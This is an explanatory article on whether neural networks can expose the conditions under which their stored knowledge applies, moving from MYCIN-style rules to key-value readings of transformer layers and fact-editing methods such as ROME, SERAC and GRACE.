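# How neural networks can expose the conditions under which their stored knowledge applies

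## What it means for a network to show when its knowledge applies

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn facts this way, such as capital cities, drug interactions and the names of officeholders. Nobody enters the facts one at a time, and the weights contain no readable list of them. The weights also lack the notes that a careful reference book includes with a fact, such as the period it covers and its exceptions. AI researchers were asking before language models existed whether people can extract a network's knowledge in readable form, item by item and with its conditions attached, and the question is still open.

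### Rules that carry their preconditions

Expert systems, the advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, mostly stored their knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections, had about 500. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one that concludes there is suggestive evidence for *E. coli* if the culture came from blood, the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, it entered by way of the urine, and the patient has had neither a genito-urinary procedure nor treatment for cystitis. A physician could read the rule and dispute a clause. Because the rules followed a standard format, the program could search them too. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN printed the number of the rule that might have concluded streptococcus and the clause that had blocked it. That clause required the organism to be a coccus, and the data already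 showed that it was not.

Experts rarely think of every exception in advance, so ripple-down rules let them add exceptions as new cases arise. The method grew out of the upkeep of a pathology program called Garvan ES1. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates it with a rule that classifies croaking animals as frogs. If the next animal is a toad, which also croaks, the expert keeps the frog rule and adds an exception beneath it. To write the exception, she must pick a feature that separates this toad from the original frog, such as its black spots. The system stores the toad with the new rule, as it stored the frog with the old one. Every rule therefore has written conditions and the case that prompted it, and Richards writes that the stored cases "provide the context for when the rules are valid".

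Schwartz, Wiles and colleagues (1993), in *Connectionist, rule-based and Bayesian decision aids*, argued that networks should in principle be able to learn difficult diagnoses without a causal theory linking signs to diseases. A network trained on the same frogs and toads, or on the same blood cultures, might match the rules' answers case for case, yet it would contain no clause for anyone to read. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, traced this to the way networks store knowledge. A network merges knowledge with the process that retrieves it, and also merges the items of knowledge with one another. She credited the merging of items with the network's ability to generalise and to survive damage. If she was right, a network that kept its items separate enough to show their preconditions would lose some of that ability.

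Even a good rule system was only partly explicit. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a paper on MYCIN, points out that the system's rules compress models of disease without stating them. The *E. coli* rule, for example, gives its preconditions but doesn't explain why a urinary point of entry should matter.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to it

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) gave the best-known early formulation of the problem in *The Cognizer's Innards*. They wrote that what a network has learned is knowledge "in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". Dennett (1993) quotes the phrase in *Learning and Labeling*, a commentary on their paper, and adds the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The behaviour has an obvious evolutionary rationale that is in some sense present in the chick's wiring, but the chick can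 use it only to push eggs.

Children go further, according to Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist. She hypothesized that a child who has mastered a skill goes on to recode it in a form that the rest of the mind can use. She called this representational redescription, and *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) describes it as information in a cognitive system becoming explicit knowledge to that system. For example, a young child can draw a person by running through a fixed routine. When asked to draw a man who does not exist, an older child can leave out a leg, and later can swap an arm with a leg, because the routine now has parts that the child can change. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that learning in the networks of the time ended at the fixed routine, whereas children go on to recode it.

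Abrahamsen doubted that the child needs a second, recoded copy of the skill. The child already has concepts of legs and arms, and might simply learn to apply them to the old routine and identify its parts. She thought this was the simpler explanation, though she granted that the choice was not easy and that somebody would have to build and test both. Anyone who works with a trained network today faces the same choice between writing a new statement of what the network knows and developing better ways to operate on the existing weights.

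Nearly thirty years after Karmiloff-Smith's original complaint, McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, agrees with her that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He recalls her telling him that his own network model of child development left out the part she cared about most. He also reports some progress by his former student Andrew Lampinen, who built a system in which a pattern of activity sets the weights of a second network, so the pattern compactly describes what that network can do. Another network then learned to transform the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and after practice on some games it could do the same for others. But Lampinen had set up the redescription himself, and Karmiloff-Smith wanted a learner that does this unprompted. McClelland concluded in 2021 that no existing architecture did.

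### Explicit and addressable

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith asked what a system can do with its own knowledge, whereas an auditor or engineer wants to read that knowledge from outside. A network might use its knowledge very flexibly even if no one outside can read it, and a researcher might decode from the weights a fact that the network never produces in any answer.

Psychologists usually call knowledge explicit if a person can articulate it and implicit otherwise (Kirsh, 2009, *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*). This test works well enough for people but badly for language models, which can put almost everything they have learned into words if asked the right question. Nearly all their factual knowledge would count as explicit, even though they state it without the conditions under which it applies.

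*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Knowledge is explicit if it is stored in a medium separate from the system that produced it, where others can read, cite and revise it directly. It is implicit if it exists only in a model's parameters (weights) or temporary internal activity. A person can inspect an explicit item, correct it without retraining anything, combine it with other items, transfer it to a different model, test it against new data and trace it to a source. Implicit knowledge allows these things only to a limited extent, if at all, though Gao and colleagues still think it is indispensable for perception and fluent language.

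Stored knowledge is addressable when it has an address, which is anything that selects it for use, such as a search query, a lookup key or an index entry. MYCIN's rules had addresses because, for each medical quantity, the system kept a ready-made list of the rules whose conclusions concerned it. Dennett's commentary illustrates what a good address needs with the example of someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key. She should put a check mark on each box when she finishes with it, rather than a faint smudge, because boxes pick up smudges anyway. The mark has to be distinctive and easy to recognise regardless of what is in the box.

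An item can be explicit or addressable without being both. Notes in an unsorted heap are explicit but barely addressable. A memory made of numerical vectors, each with its own key, is addressable, but Gao and colleagues do not consider it explicit because people cannot read the vectors.

### Access, validity and reliability

Someone who asks when a piece of knowledge applies may be asking about the network, the world, or the network's track record. Take the claim "the prime minister of country X is Y". Suppose Y took office in March 2023 and lost an election in June 2026, and the model's training text ends in 2025.

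The access condition of a stored item is the set of inputs, or internal states, on which the network uses it. A network may give the right name when asked "Who is the prime minister of X?" but fail to give the office when asked "What office does Y hold?" It might also fail when the question is in another language, or when the fact is an intermediate step, as in "How old is the prime minister of X?" Gao and colleagues, summarizing earlier experiments, note that knowledge in the weights can be usable in only one direction, and that it can be hard to extract unless the training text presented it in varied forms. An experimenter can map an access condition by changing the input and recording the output, without knowing who the prime minister of X is.

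The validity condition is the set of circumstances in which the claim is true, here the months from March 2023 to June 2026. For other claims it might be a population, an environment or a list of exceptions. Probing the network cannot establish this condition, because it is a fact about country X. In July 2026 the access condition will be unchanged, so the model will still answer "Y" to the same wordings, but that answer will be wrong.

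The reliability condition is the range of questions on which the network's answers are likely to be right. It belongs to a class of questions and not to any single fact. If *Q* is the class "who heads the government of country Z?", with Z running over all countries, then reliability on *Q* is

*r(Q)* = (questions in *Q* that the model answers correctly) / (all questions in *Q*),

and the reliability condition describes the classes for which *r* is high enough for the purpose at hand. A model might score 0.95 on large countries and 0.6 on small ones (the figures are invented). That is useful to know before relying on it, but it does not reveal that X is one of the errors. For that, the date of the election is worth more than any percentage.

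In the old rule systems, the conditions under which a rule is used can differ from those under which it is true, even though every rule is written down. A MYCIN rule takes effect only if its premises hold, so the printed rule is a fair guide to when it will be used. How well it shows when the rule is true depends on what the expert remembered to write down. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, recall the "pregnant male", a perhaps apocryphal patient whom an expert system declared pregnant from laboratory results because no rule stated that only females become pregnant.

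Their remedy was a separate mechanism that recorded the values seen in earlier cases for each path through the rules and issued a warning whenever a new case fell outside them. In a first trial, in which people rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error but also raised needless alarms in some 40% of cases. In a larger evaluation with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all. So legible preconditions were not enough to show how far to trust the system. There is little reason to expect that a single method will deliver all three conditions for a neural network, where the preconditions are not even legible.

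### The parts of a language model

Almost all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that layer.

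A layer typically has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token, the model computes how much weight to give to itself and to every earlier token, and adds the weighted mixture to the token's hidden state. In "The prime minister of X is", attention is how the hidden state at "is" comes to depend on "X". The feed-forward layer (the name is standard, although it is only part of a layer) then transforms each hidden state on its own. Leaving out some rescaling steps, it computes

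*h′* = *h* + *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁ *h*),

where *h* is the hidden state, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of weights, and *f* is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Training adjusts the model's weights a little at a time, over a great deal of text, to make the correct next token more probable. Training on a 2024 article that names Y as prime minister therefore makes the model more likely to predict Y. The article's date affects this update only if it appears in the text, where the model processes it as ordinary tokens. The procedure has no separate field for when a fact became true or stopped being true. The update that makes Y more likely also changes weights that many other facts depend on.

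Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make a model follow instructions. A variant that uses fewer computing resources leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in *W*. Engineers can keep an adapter as a separate file and attach or remove it. They can therefore locate what the adapter learned as a whole, though the file is no more readable than the weights it modifies.

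### Four views

Researchers disagree about where the missing conditions should come from. Some hold that the weights already contain addresses, meaning internal patterns that select particular facts, and that researchers need to find and read them. Others would train the addresses in by building the network from the start with a memory whose entries it looks up by key. Others, including Gao and colleagues, want to keep knowledge in a separate store of readable records, so that the weights are never its only authoritative copy. Some would train the model to produce verbal descriptions of its knowledge, how likely it is to be right, and what triggers its behaviour.

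## Reading the weights as a memory with keys

The strongest argument that stored knowledge already has addresses begins with the feed-forward formula *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁ *x*), where *x* is the hidden state that enters the layer. Call the *i*-th row of *W*₁ the key *k*ᵢ, and the *i*-th column of *W*₂ the value *v*ᵢ. Multiplying *x* by *W*₁ gives one number for each key, *x*·*k*ᵢ, which is large when the hidden state points the same way as the key. After *f* has transformed these numbers, *W*₂ adds up the values in the resulting proportions:

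output = *f*(*x*·*k*₁) *v*₁ + *f*(*x*·*k*₂) *v*₂ + … = Σᵢ *f*(*x*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ.

The rearrangement is exact. If *f* is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a value reaches the output only when its key gives a positive match. Each key is then an access condition that determines which hidden states the network uses the value on, and how much of it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula matches that of a neural memory, an earlier type of network designed as a lookup table, except that a neural memory rescales the match strengths to sum to one. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so on this reading most of the model consists of keys and values.

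There is also a reason to expect training to produce keys. Take a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds a term *g xᵀ* to *W*, where *x* is the current training input and *g* is the correction to the output. After many steps *W* = *W*₀ + Σₜ *g*ₜ*x*ₜᵀ, and for a new input

*Wx* = *W*₀*x* + Σₜ *g*ₜ (*x*ₜ·*x*).

Every training input thus acts as a key, and the correction made at that step acts as its value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this form to connect a network's predictions to particular training examples. But the trained matrix holds only the sum, and nobody can recover the separate terms from the matrix alone. The formula also holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, so it doesn't by itself show whether the keys correspond to anything a person would recognise.

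### What activates a key

Geva and colleagues checked this by hand. They sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer language model that was trained on Wikipedia text and had 4,096 keys per layer. They ran the training sentences through the model and, for each of the 160 sampled keys, kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a key's 25 beginnings.

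The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings matched some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly about wording. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, they were more often about meaning. A key in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and a key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

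The values were harder to read. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, then compared the top word with the one that followed the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two words almost never matched in the lower layers, but matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. That rate is low, but thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%.

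Some keys also respond to unrelated subjects. The strongest triggers of one key in layer 5 include text about players pressing a button, a wrestling move called the Gorilla press and several post-game press conferences. The main condition for activating this key is that the text ends in the word "press". Keys also usually act together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in that layer. Even a complete, labelled list of keys would therefore not be a list of facts, because most predictions come from a blend of hundreds of entries. A researcher who wants the entry for a particular fact has to find it some other way.

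### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began with the hidden states. They asked which ones a model relies on when it completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
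2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue from there.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A state with a large effect contains enough information about the subject to restore the answer even though the subject's name is corrupted.

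Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 hidden state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward layers' contribution at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they froze the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values, restoring states in the lowest layers lost its effect. Freezing attention produced no similar drop.

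They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a two-layer toy model, where the earlier feed-forward layer had the larger effect.

### Writing a new entry

If a middle layer works as a lookup table, we should be able to change one fact by rewriting one entry. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only a single layer's second matrix, *W*₂, which I will write as *W* below.

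Geva and colleagues treat each row of *W*₁ as a key, whereas in this procedure Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of activations, *f*(*W*₁*x*), as one key, which *W* maps to the layer's output. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) call these the per-neuron and per-layer interpretations and note that the per-layer one allows infinitely many keys.

Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. She first needs the key *k*∗ for the subject. She has the model generate 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, puts each in front of "Space Needle", records the activations at the last token of the name, and averages them. Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name.

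Next she needs a value *v*∗ that stands for "is in Paris". With the weights fixed, she uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the vector replaces the layer's output at the last token of the name. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

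Finally she changes the matrix:

*W′* = *W* + (*v*∗ − *W k*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

Here *C* = *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are keys recorded from a sample of Wikipedia text. *C* describes which directions ordinary keys occupy and how they vary together. Multiplying *W′* by *k*∗ cancels the denominator and gives exactly *v*∗, so the edited matrix stores the new entry.

The formula gives the least disruptive change that does this. If the engineer adds a matrix Δ to *W*, the output for an ordinary key *k* moves by Δ*k*, and the total squared movement over the Wikipedia sample is the trace of Δ*C*Δᵀ. Minimising that total, subject to Δ*k*∗ = *v*∗ − *W k*∗, gives the update above. The factor *C*⁻¹ reduces the change's effect along directions that are heavily used in ordinary text.

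Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one for essentially all of the statements, and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements also produced the new answers, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. This is good evidence that the layer's keys distinguish one subject from similar ones, though harder tests later exposed side effects. The edits also worked in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks.

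The procedure needs little more than a matrix to treat as a memory, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. An inserted entry is easier to find than a fact learned from text, because the update is a single column multiplied by a single row and leaves an isolated mark in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) used this mark to identify which layer had been edited and which relation the edit concerned.

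### How far an entry reaches

A two-dimensional example shows what kind of access condition the edit creates. Let *W* and *C* both be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let *k*∗ = (1, 0) and *v*∗ = (0, 1). Before the edit, *W k*∗ = (1, 0), so the required change in output is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and the formula gives

*W′* = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

After the edit, the key (1, 0) produces (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1). The key (0.8, 0.6), which lies between them, used to produce (0.8, 0.6) and now produces (0, 1.4). Its output has moved by (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.8 times the change for the key (1, 0).

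In general, a key *k* receives the fraction

*s*(*k*) = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

of the change. The condition for using the new fact is therefore a graded overlap, with no stated boundary. Nothing in the matrix marks 0.8 as close enough to count as a rewording or 0.3 as a different subject. The overlap also depends on *C*, and so on the sample of text behind it. If the two coordinates of ordinary keys tend to rise together, say *C* = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], then the same edit gives (0.8, 0.6) only 0.5 of the change, while (0, 1), which was safe before, receives −0.5 of it.

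In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) describe the same gap in low-rank edits generally. They write that part of such an update already serves as an address, but that nobody has trained it to separate rewordings of a request from related questions that the edit should not affect. When they scored prompts using raw activations, a randomly chosen prompt that should trigger an edit scored higher than one that should not about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their system trains the address, so it belongs among the editors with a learned scope.

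MEMIT, the successor to ROME, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reuses its rule for sizing the change at each layer, which is to divide the gap between the current and desired output by the number of layers left to edit. With five layers, the first edit covers a fifth of the gap and the last covers whatever remains.

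AlphaEdit changes the reach of an edit more directly. It restricts the update to directions orthogonal to the keys of preserved knowledge, so that Δ*k* = 0 for each protected key and its output stays the same. In the example above, protecting (0.8, 0.6) forces the update to act along (0.6, −0.8). *k*∗ still receives all of the change, but the key (0, 1) receives −1.33 times the change. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid such side effects. But the method protects only the keys that the engineer sampled, or others like them. The engineer thus specifies where the edit should have no effect, but still does not specify where it should apply.

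### Whether tracing finds the right place

ROME's success seemed to confirm the tracing results because, on average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues had found the largest effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this match also held for individual facts. If a model stores one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, then editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact.

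They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of every layer and then tried ROME edits at nine different layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, a stronger tracing effect went with a slightly less successful edit (correlation −0.13). Across all the layers they tried, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

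ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so much of the variation in its scores may be the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. There the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task called Fact Forcing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name. That task closely copies the conditions of the tracing experiment.

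Hase and colleagues themselves offer one reply, which is that tracing and editing show different things. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where an engineer can change the answer, and a change in one layer may override what other layers contribute. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, tracing is still useful for studying information flow, but a successful edit doesn't prove where the original fact was stored.

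Case studies with a current inspection tool support the same conclusion. Benz and colleagues built KnowledgeDebugger to let researchers trace a prompt, apply an edit and watch the leading candidate words change from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, they traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got a different layer for each (16, 12 and 20). They then used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, words related to South Africa first appeared among the top candidates at layer 39. After it, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit looks more like a shortcut around the original entry than a replacement for it, because a replacement should have produced the new answer at about the same depth as the old one. These are a handful of examples, and Benz and colleagues say the variation between wordings needs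 deeper study.

Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, runs ROME at the default layer in EasyEdit, a widely used editing library. The original finding that has held up best is the importance of the last token of the subject's name, where ROME performs better on average, though Hase and colleagues note that fact-by-fact evidence would be stronger than the averages now available.

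### Sparse features as cleaner keys

Another way to improve the addresses is to replace keys like the one for "press" with keys that each respond to a single idea. A transcoder is a small network that researchers train to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input *x*. It computes *z* = ReLU(*E x*) and approximates the layer's output as *D z*, where *E* and *D* are new matrices. A training penalty keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry, called a feature, has a key in *E* and a value in *D*. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but it reconstructs activations from themselves instead of predicting a layer's output from its input.

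Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much this helps. In one test, a language model read text that activated a key, wrote a short description of the pattern, and used it to predict whether new text would activate the key. This comes close to stating an access condition in words and checking it. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the original keys scored 0.71, sparse autoencoder features 0.78 and transcoder features 0.79, where 1 is perfect. But keys from a network with random weights scored 0.68, so most of the score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

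A newer human inspection was less encouraging than the one from 2020. One annotator looked at the ten strongest triggers for each of 50 original keys and found no clear pattern for 36 of them. The annotator also found no clear pattern for 35 of 50 sparse autoencoder features and 23 of 50 transcoder features, though the transcoder's additional readable features mostly concerned surface wording. The two studies used different models and different standards. Geva and colleagues counted any pattern that recurred in three of 25 examples, and allowed several patterns per key. Still, the newer result makes it hard to claim that most keys in a current model have an obvious meaning.

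It is also unclear whether a transcoder's keys exist in the original model. Ye and colleagues compared the directions of the values and found that 66% of the transcoder's features had no close counterpart in the layer it was trained to imitate. These features may be simpler parts of the layer's mixed entries, or training the transcoder may have created them, and the researchers could not tell which. The second explanation is a serious possibility because, in earlier work they cite, sparse autoencoders produced interpretable features even from a randomly initialised transformer.

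Such features can support edits, whatever their origin. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records which transcoder features are active when a model gives the old answer. It estimates each feature's direct influence on each later one by multiplying the influence per unit of activation by the activation. If *A* is the matrix of these direct influences, the total influence along paths of every length is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I* when *A* is small enough. *SCAN* keeps only the features with the most influence. These features locate a fact more precisely than a choice of layer does. In the models examined, more than 75% of them were at the last token of the prompt or the last token of the subject's name.

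The edit then changes the values of the selected features at the subject's last token. Before applying the edit to a new prompt, the system compares the features selected for that prompt with the stored set. It computes their overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. If an edit has 10 stored features and a new prompt has 12, and they share 8, the overlap is 8/14, or about 0.57. The edit takes effect only if the overlap is above a fixed threshold.

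This method specifies more clearly than ROME when the model will use an entry. An engineer can list the features, inspect what triggers them and read the threshold. Liu and colleagues also report that their models kept their general abilities after 3,000 successive edits, while models edited with rival methods deteriorated. But the explicit condition is part of the added editing system, since the features come from a separately trained network and the engineer chooses the threshold.

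### What goes into a key

Guo and colleagues compared the makeup of keys in two kinds of language model. Most language models process text only from left to right, so in the prompt "X has a prime minister called", the key at "X" cannot reflect that the question is about a prime minister. The model selects the relevant property later, at the end of the prompt. A feed-forward key at the subject is therefore only part of the fact's access condition, and later attention has to supply the rest.

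Masked diffusion language models, by contrast, fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. In one such model, LLaDA-8B, Guo and colleagues found that the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the hidden state at the subject. When they restricted the subject's attention to those relation words, the layer kept 84% of its causal effect. Feed-forward layers 1 to 8 then use the combined state to look up the fact. Different wordings therefore produce different keys, so questions about one fact occupy a region of activation space rather than a single point. Guo and colleagues built an editor that fits one value across several keys for questions that name the subject, and another across several keys for reversed questions, which name the object. It raised the model's accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2%.

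These results make the access condition more precise, but they do not supply a validity condition. In the earlier example, country X's prime minister Y lost office in June 2026 and was succeeded by Z. An engineer who uses ROME to replace Y with Z builds the key by averaging over random text placed before the country's name. The averaging is meant to make the edit work whatever comes before the name, including "In 2024". The key for a question about 2024 is therefore likely to overlap heavily with the edited one, and the layer will push the answer towards Z, even though Y was in office that year. If the date comes after the name, a left-to-right model cannot include it in that key.

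A network could learn keys that respond to dates, just as Geva and colleagues found one that responds to unfinished time ranges. Such a key would still only detect a date in the text, so it would respond in the same way to "In 2024, the prime minister of X was Y" and to the same sentence with the wrong name. The edit also removes useful information, because the new matrix returns only the value for Z for the key *k*∗ and has no entry showing that Y held the office until June 2026.

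## Editors that learn where a changed fact applies

With ROME, an engineer chooses the new fact, but the overlap between activations determines which questions receive it. Li and colleagues argue that the engineer should build the condition deliberately and store it beside the fact. They split editing into two problems. The write problem is what to add to a layer's output so that the model gives the new answer, and the address problem is which hidden states should receive the addition. For example, an edit to a woman's birthplace should change the answer to every wording of the birthplace question but leave the question about her employer alone. Even a perfect write works only on the training prompt if the address is too narrow, and it also changes the answer about her employer if the address is too broad.

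### What counts as the right scope

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, defined the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, its scope includes different wordings of the question of who is prime minister, but also "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". The difficult inputs lie near the boundary of the scope. Some are in scope but take a step of reasoning to answer, like the one about Theresa May. Others resemble in-scope inputs but are out of scope, such as a question about the class of one warship when the edit concerns another.

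This definition depends on what is true, so no editor can apply it using the model alone. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. They specified it by example, giving each training edit some inputs whose answers should change and some whose answers should not. A learned address is therefore a guess about an edit's scope, based on examples.

The usual scores sample that boundary at three points. Suppose an engineer makes *T* edits, each with a prompt *x*ₜ and a new answer *y*ₜ. Let *x*′ₜ be a rewording of the prompt, *u*ₜ an unrelated prompt, *f*₀ the original model and *f* the edited one. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, define them (they call efficacy "reliability"),

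efficacy = share of edits with *f*(*x*ₜ) = *y*ₜ,

generalisation = share with *f*(*x*′ₜ) = *y*ₜ,

locality = share with *f*(*u*ₜ) = *f*₀(*u*ₜ).

Locality compares the edited model with the old model rather than with the truth, so an editor that does nothing gets a perfect locality score. An editor that recognises only the exact training prompt scores 1 for efficacy, 0 for generalisation and 1 for locality. Wang and colleagues average the three scores, which would give this editor 0.67, while Liu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which would give it 0.

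### Three memories beside the model

Mitchell and colleagues' editor, SERAC, leaves the original model unchanged and stores each edit as text. It adds two smaller networks, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model. The scope classifier takes a stored edit *z* and a new input *x* and estimates the probability *g*(*z*, *x*) that the edit applies to the input. The counterfactual model takes the same pair and answers as though the edit were true. For each new input, SERAC finds the stored edit with the highest probability. If that probability is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model answers; otherwise, the original model does.

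In the faster version of the classifier, a network turns the edit and the question into vectors *e*(*z*) and *e*(*x*) and treats their negative squared distance as the logarithm of the probability:

*g*(*z*, *x*) = exp(−‖*e*(*z*) − *e*(*x*)‖²).

The 0.5 cut-off then corresponds to a fixed distance of √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so each edit covers a sphere of the same size. In a question-answering test with difficult cases and ten edits at a time, SERAC answered 91.3% of in-scope questions correctly and changed 2.8% of the answers it should have left alone. The best competing method got 51.5% of the in-scope questions right.

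Because the classifier that decides whether an edit applies is separate from the counterfactual model that answers using the edit, Mitchell and colleagues could see which one failed. On the difficult in-scope questions, the counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time when it received the edit, but the classifier identified only 85.5% of those questions as in scope. A slower classifier, which reads the edit and the question together instead of comparing a separate vector for each, raised overall success from about 92% to 98%. On out-of-scope questions, the counterfactual model was right at most 12% of the time, so a question wrongly classified as in scope usually gets a wrong answer.

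SERAC needs a training set of edits with examples of their scope. GRACE, introduced by Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) in *Aging with GRACE*, is designed to correct a deployed model's errors one at a time, using only the faulty input and the right answer. It attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key, which is the activation that entered the layer on the faulty input; a value, which is a vector trained to produce the right answer; and a radius. For each new input, GRACE finds the key nearest to the activation entering the layer. If the activation falls within that key's radius, the corresponding value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as before.

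GRACE adjusts the radii as corrections come in. Suppose new entries start with a radius of 1 and the codebook has one entry, for the answer "Paris". A second correction arrives whose activation is 1.5 away from the first key, so two spheres of radius 1 would overlap. If the second correction also has the answer "Paris", GRACE enlarges the existing radius to 2 and adds no entry. If the answer is "Rome", GRACE shrinks the old radius to 0.75 and adds a new entry with the same radius, so that the two spheres just touch. In a question-answering model with 60 million parameters, GRACE fitted 1,000 corrections into 137 entries.

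GRACE gives each edit an explicit boundary, which ROME's edits lack. An engineer can detach the codebook, delete an entry, or work out which entry a question would trigger. She can control how broadly edits apply only by setting the starting radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a larger radius made edits apply to more unseen rewordings but interfered more with unrelated inputs.

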